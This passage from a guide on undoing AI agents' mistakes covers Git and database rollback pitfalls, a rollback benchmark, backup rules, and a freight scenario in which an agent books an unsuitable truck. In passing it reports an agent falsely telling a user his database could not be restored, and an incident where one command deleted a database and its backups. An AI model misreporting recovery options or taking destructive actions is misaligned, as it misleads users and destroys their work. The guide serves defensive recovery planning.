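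Git's undo failed in two ways. When a merge was pending, the documented undo for a commit restored the files but lost the markers that record a merge in progress. The more dangerous failure occurred after a colleague had added a commit. Because the undo command refers to "one commit before the latest", it removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on the disk, but no longer in the project's current history.

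An agent created a table in a SQLite database, and somebody else added a row to it. Deleting the table restored the database exactly to its original state, but also destroyed the row. A check that compared only the before and after states would have scored this as a perfect recovery. Waghmare and Sufi therefore recommend measuring separately whether the mistake is gone and whether later work survived.

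A conditional command can often meet both goals. To correct a changed value, the database restores the old one only if the row still contains what the agent wrote. In the tests, this worked when someone had changed a different row, but the command did nothing if they had changed the same row, which preserved the newer value. The database's `ROLLBACK` command didn't work because the tool had already committed the change.

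These tests used a few files and databases chosen to expose problems, so they show that the failures can happen but not how common they are. The edits were made one after another, so the tests don't cover two people saving at the same moment.

The same conflict arises between the steps of a task. *DART* (2026) chooses how far to roll back a failed step without invalidating later work that has already been committed. It recovered correctly in cases where simpler local recovery failed, and it repeated less work than rerunning the whole task. The paper concludes that a system needs both saved checkpoints and a rule for deciding which of them are safe to return to.

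### What Git commands leave behind

Chen and colleagues compared Cordon's rollback with three ordinary Git cleanups. A scripted agent took a bad step, the system undid it, and a test checked whether the work could continue. There were five scenarios and 15 trials for each method.

| Method | Median rollback time | Median time for the whole recovery | Median differences left | Work could continue |
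|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 179 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 100 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 100 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 111 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

The first two Git commands restored only files that Git was tracking, so the agent's new files remained. Adding `clean` removed them but didn't restore changed file permissions, so one scenario still failed.

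Cordon's whole recovery took longer than Git's because Cordon saves information before anything goes wrong. The extra 80 milliseconds wouldn't matter to a freight company, but 73 leftover differences might. The comparison slightly favors Cordon, because its changes were still in the shadow state and it only had to discard them. The test shows how much easier recovery is before a commit, but it doesn't cover undoing an action that has already been released, such as recalling a truck.

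The continuation test is worth copying. A list of restored files can look complete even when the program can't open one of them.

### Backups the agent can't reach

In the Replit incident of July 2025, the agent wrongly told Jason Lemkin that nobody could restore his database. If he had believed it, he might have started rebuilding by hand or overwritten something the recovery needed. The person in charge should therefore look up the recovery options in a written plan or ask the provider.

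At PocketOS, the usual backups were on the same volume as the database, so one command deleted both. Together, the two incidents suggest several rules:

- **Keep one copy under a separate account.** No token that the agent can find should be able to change or delete it.
- **Delay permanent deletion on every route,** including the API.
- **Keep copies for longer than errors go unnoticed.** If the broker keeps seven daily backups and finds a corrupted price list after ten days, every copy contains the error.
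- **Choose the interval by the work it puts at risk.** With a backup every 24 hours, a deletion just before the next one loses almost a full day of loads. With hourly backups, it loses less than an hour.
- **Write down who can start a restore, and how.** Include the provider's emergency contact, and keep the instructions somewhere other than the system they are meant to restore.

Restoring a backup is the only way to know whether it works, so staff should rehearse it. They should restore the latest copy to a separate system, time the process and try to complete an ordinary load. They should also restore a single deleted record without changing newer ones, since accidentally deleting a record is more common than losing a whole system.

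The rehearsal system needs its outside connections switched off because restoring the broker's database can cause the gate to repeat actions it has already released. A real restore carries the same risk. If the gate sends a $400 payment at 2:15 and the database, including the outbox, is then restored to its 2:00 state, the outbox will list the payment as unsent and the gate may send it again. The bank will catch the duplicate only if the request has the same idempotency key and the bank still has that key on record. The broker should keep the log of releases outside the database and compare it with the restored outbox before turning the gate back on.

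The agent's own memory may need repair too. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. It finds much more research on storing and retrieving that information than on recovering from errors in it, and calls rollback "the rarest capability". If the freight agent has saved a note that Larkin can carry frozen food, it may repeat the mistake even though every load record is now correct.

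### The wrong truck

At 2:46, a dispatcher cancels the task at the gate and pauses the automatic rules for load 48213. The gate lists four released actions and none waiting. The carrier's app shows the driver on the road, and the bank confirms the $400 transaction.

The broker first considers whether to leave the plan in place. Frozen food can't travel in this truck, so the broker has to undo the plan, which could cost up to $600. If the only problem were that Larkin charged $300 more than another carrier, the cheapest option would be to let the truck continue.

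| Order | Effect | Repair | What the broker can't restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The text | A message that the 4:00 time is wrong and that a new one will follow by 3:30 | Anything the receiver did after reading the first text |
| 2 | The driver release | A call to Larkin, which tells the driver to turn around | Fuel and duty hours |
| 3 | The $400 advance | A request for its return | Whatever Larkin is entitled to keep or refuses to return |
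| 4 | The booking | Cancellation under the contract | The $150 fee |

Two dispatchers handle the first two repairs at the same time, since neither repair has to wait for the other. The text doesn't give a new arrival time yet, because the broker has no refrigerated truck and a second wrong time would be worse than none.

The payment went to the intended company in the intended amount, so the broker can't claim a banking error and can only ask for the money back. Larkin agrees to return $200, which is the advance minus the $150 fee and $50 for fuel. The dispatcher gets this in writing, then cancels the booking.

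The load record still lists Larkin Trucking as the carrier. Restoring the 2:00 copy would fix that, but it would also erase the new dock number a colleague added at 2:30. To keep the dock number, the dispatcher has the gate clear the carrier's name only if it is still "Larkin Trucking", and set the status to "proposed", which triggers nothing.

The search for a refrigerated truck starts as a new plan, with its own trial run, hold and approval. The broker also adds a fixed rule that compares the trailer type with the load before any booking. Once a suitable carrier has accepted and its driver has left, the receiver gets the new arrival time. The customer who owns the frozen food also gets a call, because the delay may affect their plans.

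When the broker checks again the next morning, the $200 has arrived and Larkin's system shows no active load. But the billing program had sent the customer an invoice for Larkin's truck at 2:31, before anyone noticed the mistake. The invoice isn't in the gate's log because the agent never requested it. The broker sends a correction and adds the billing program to its inventory.
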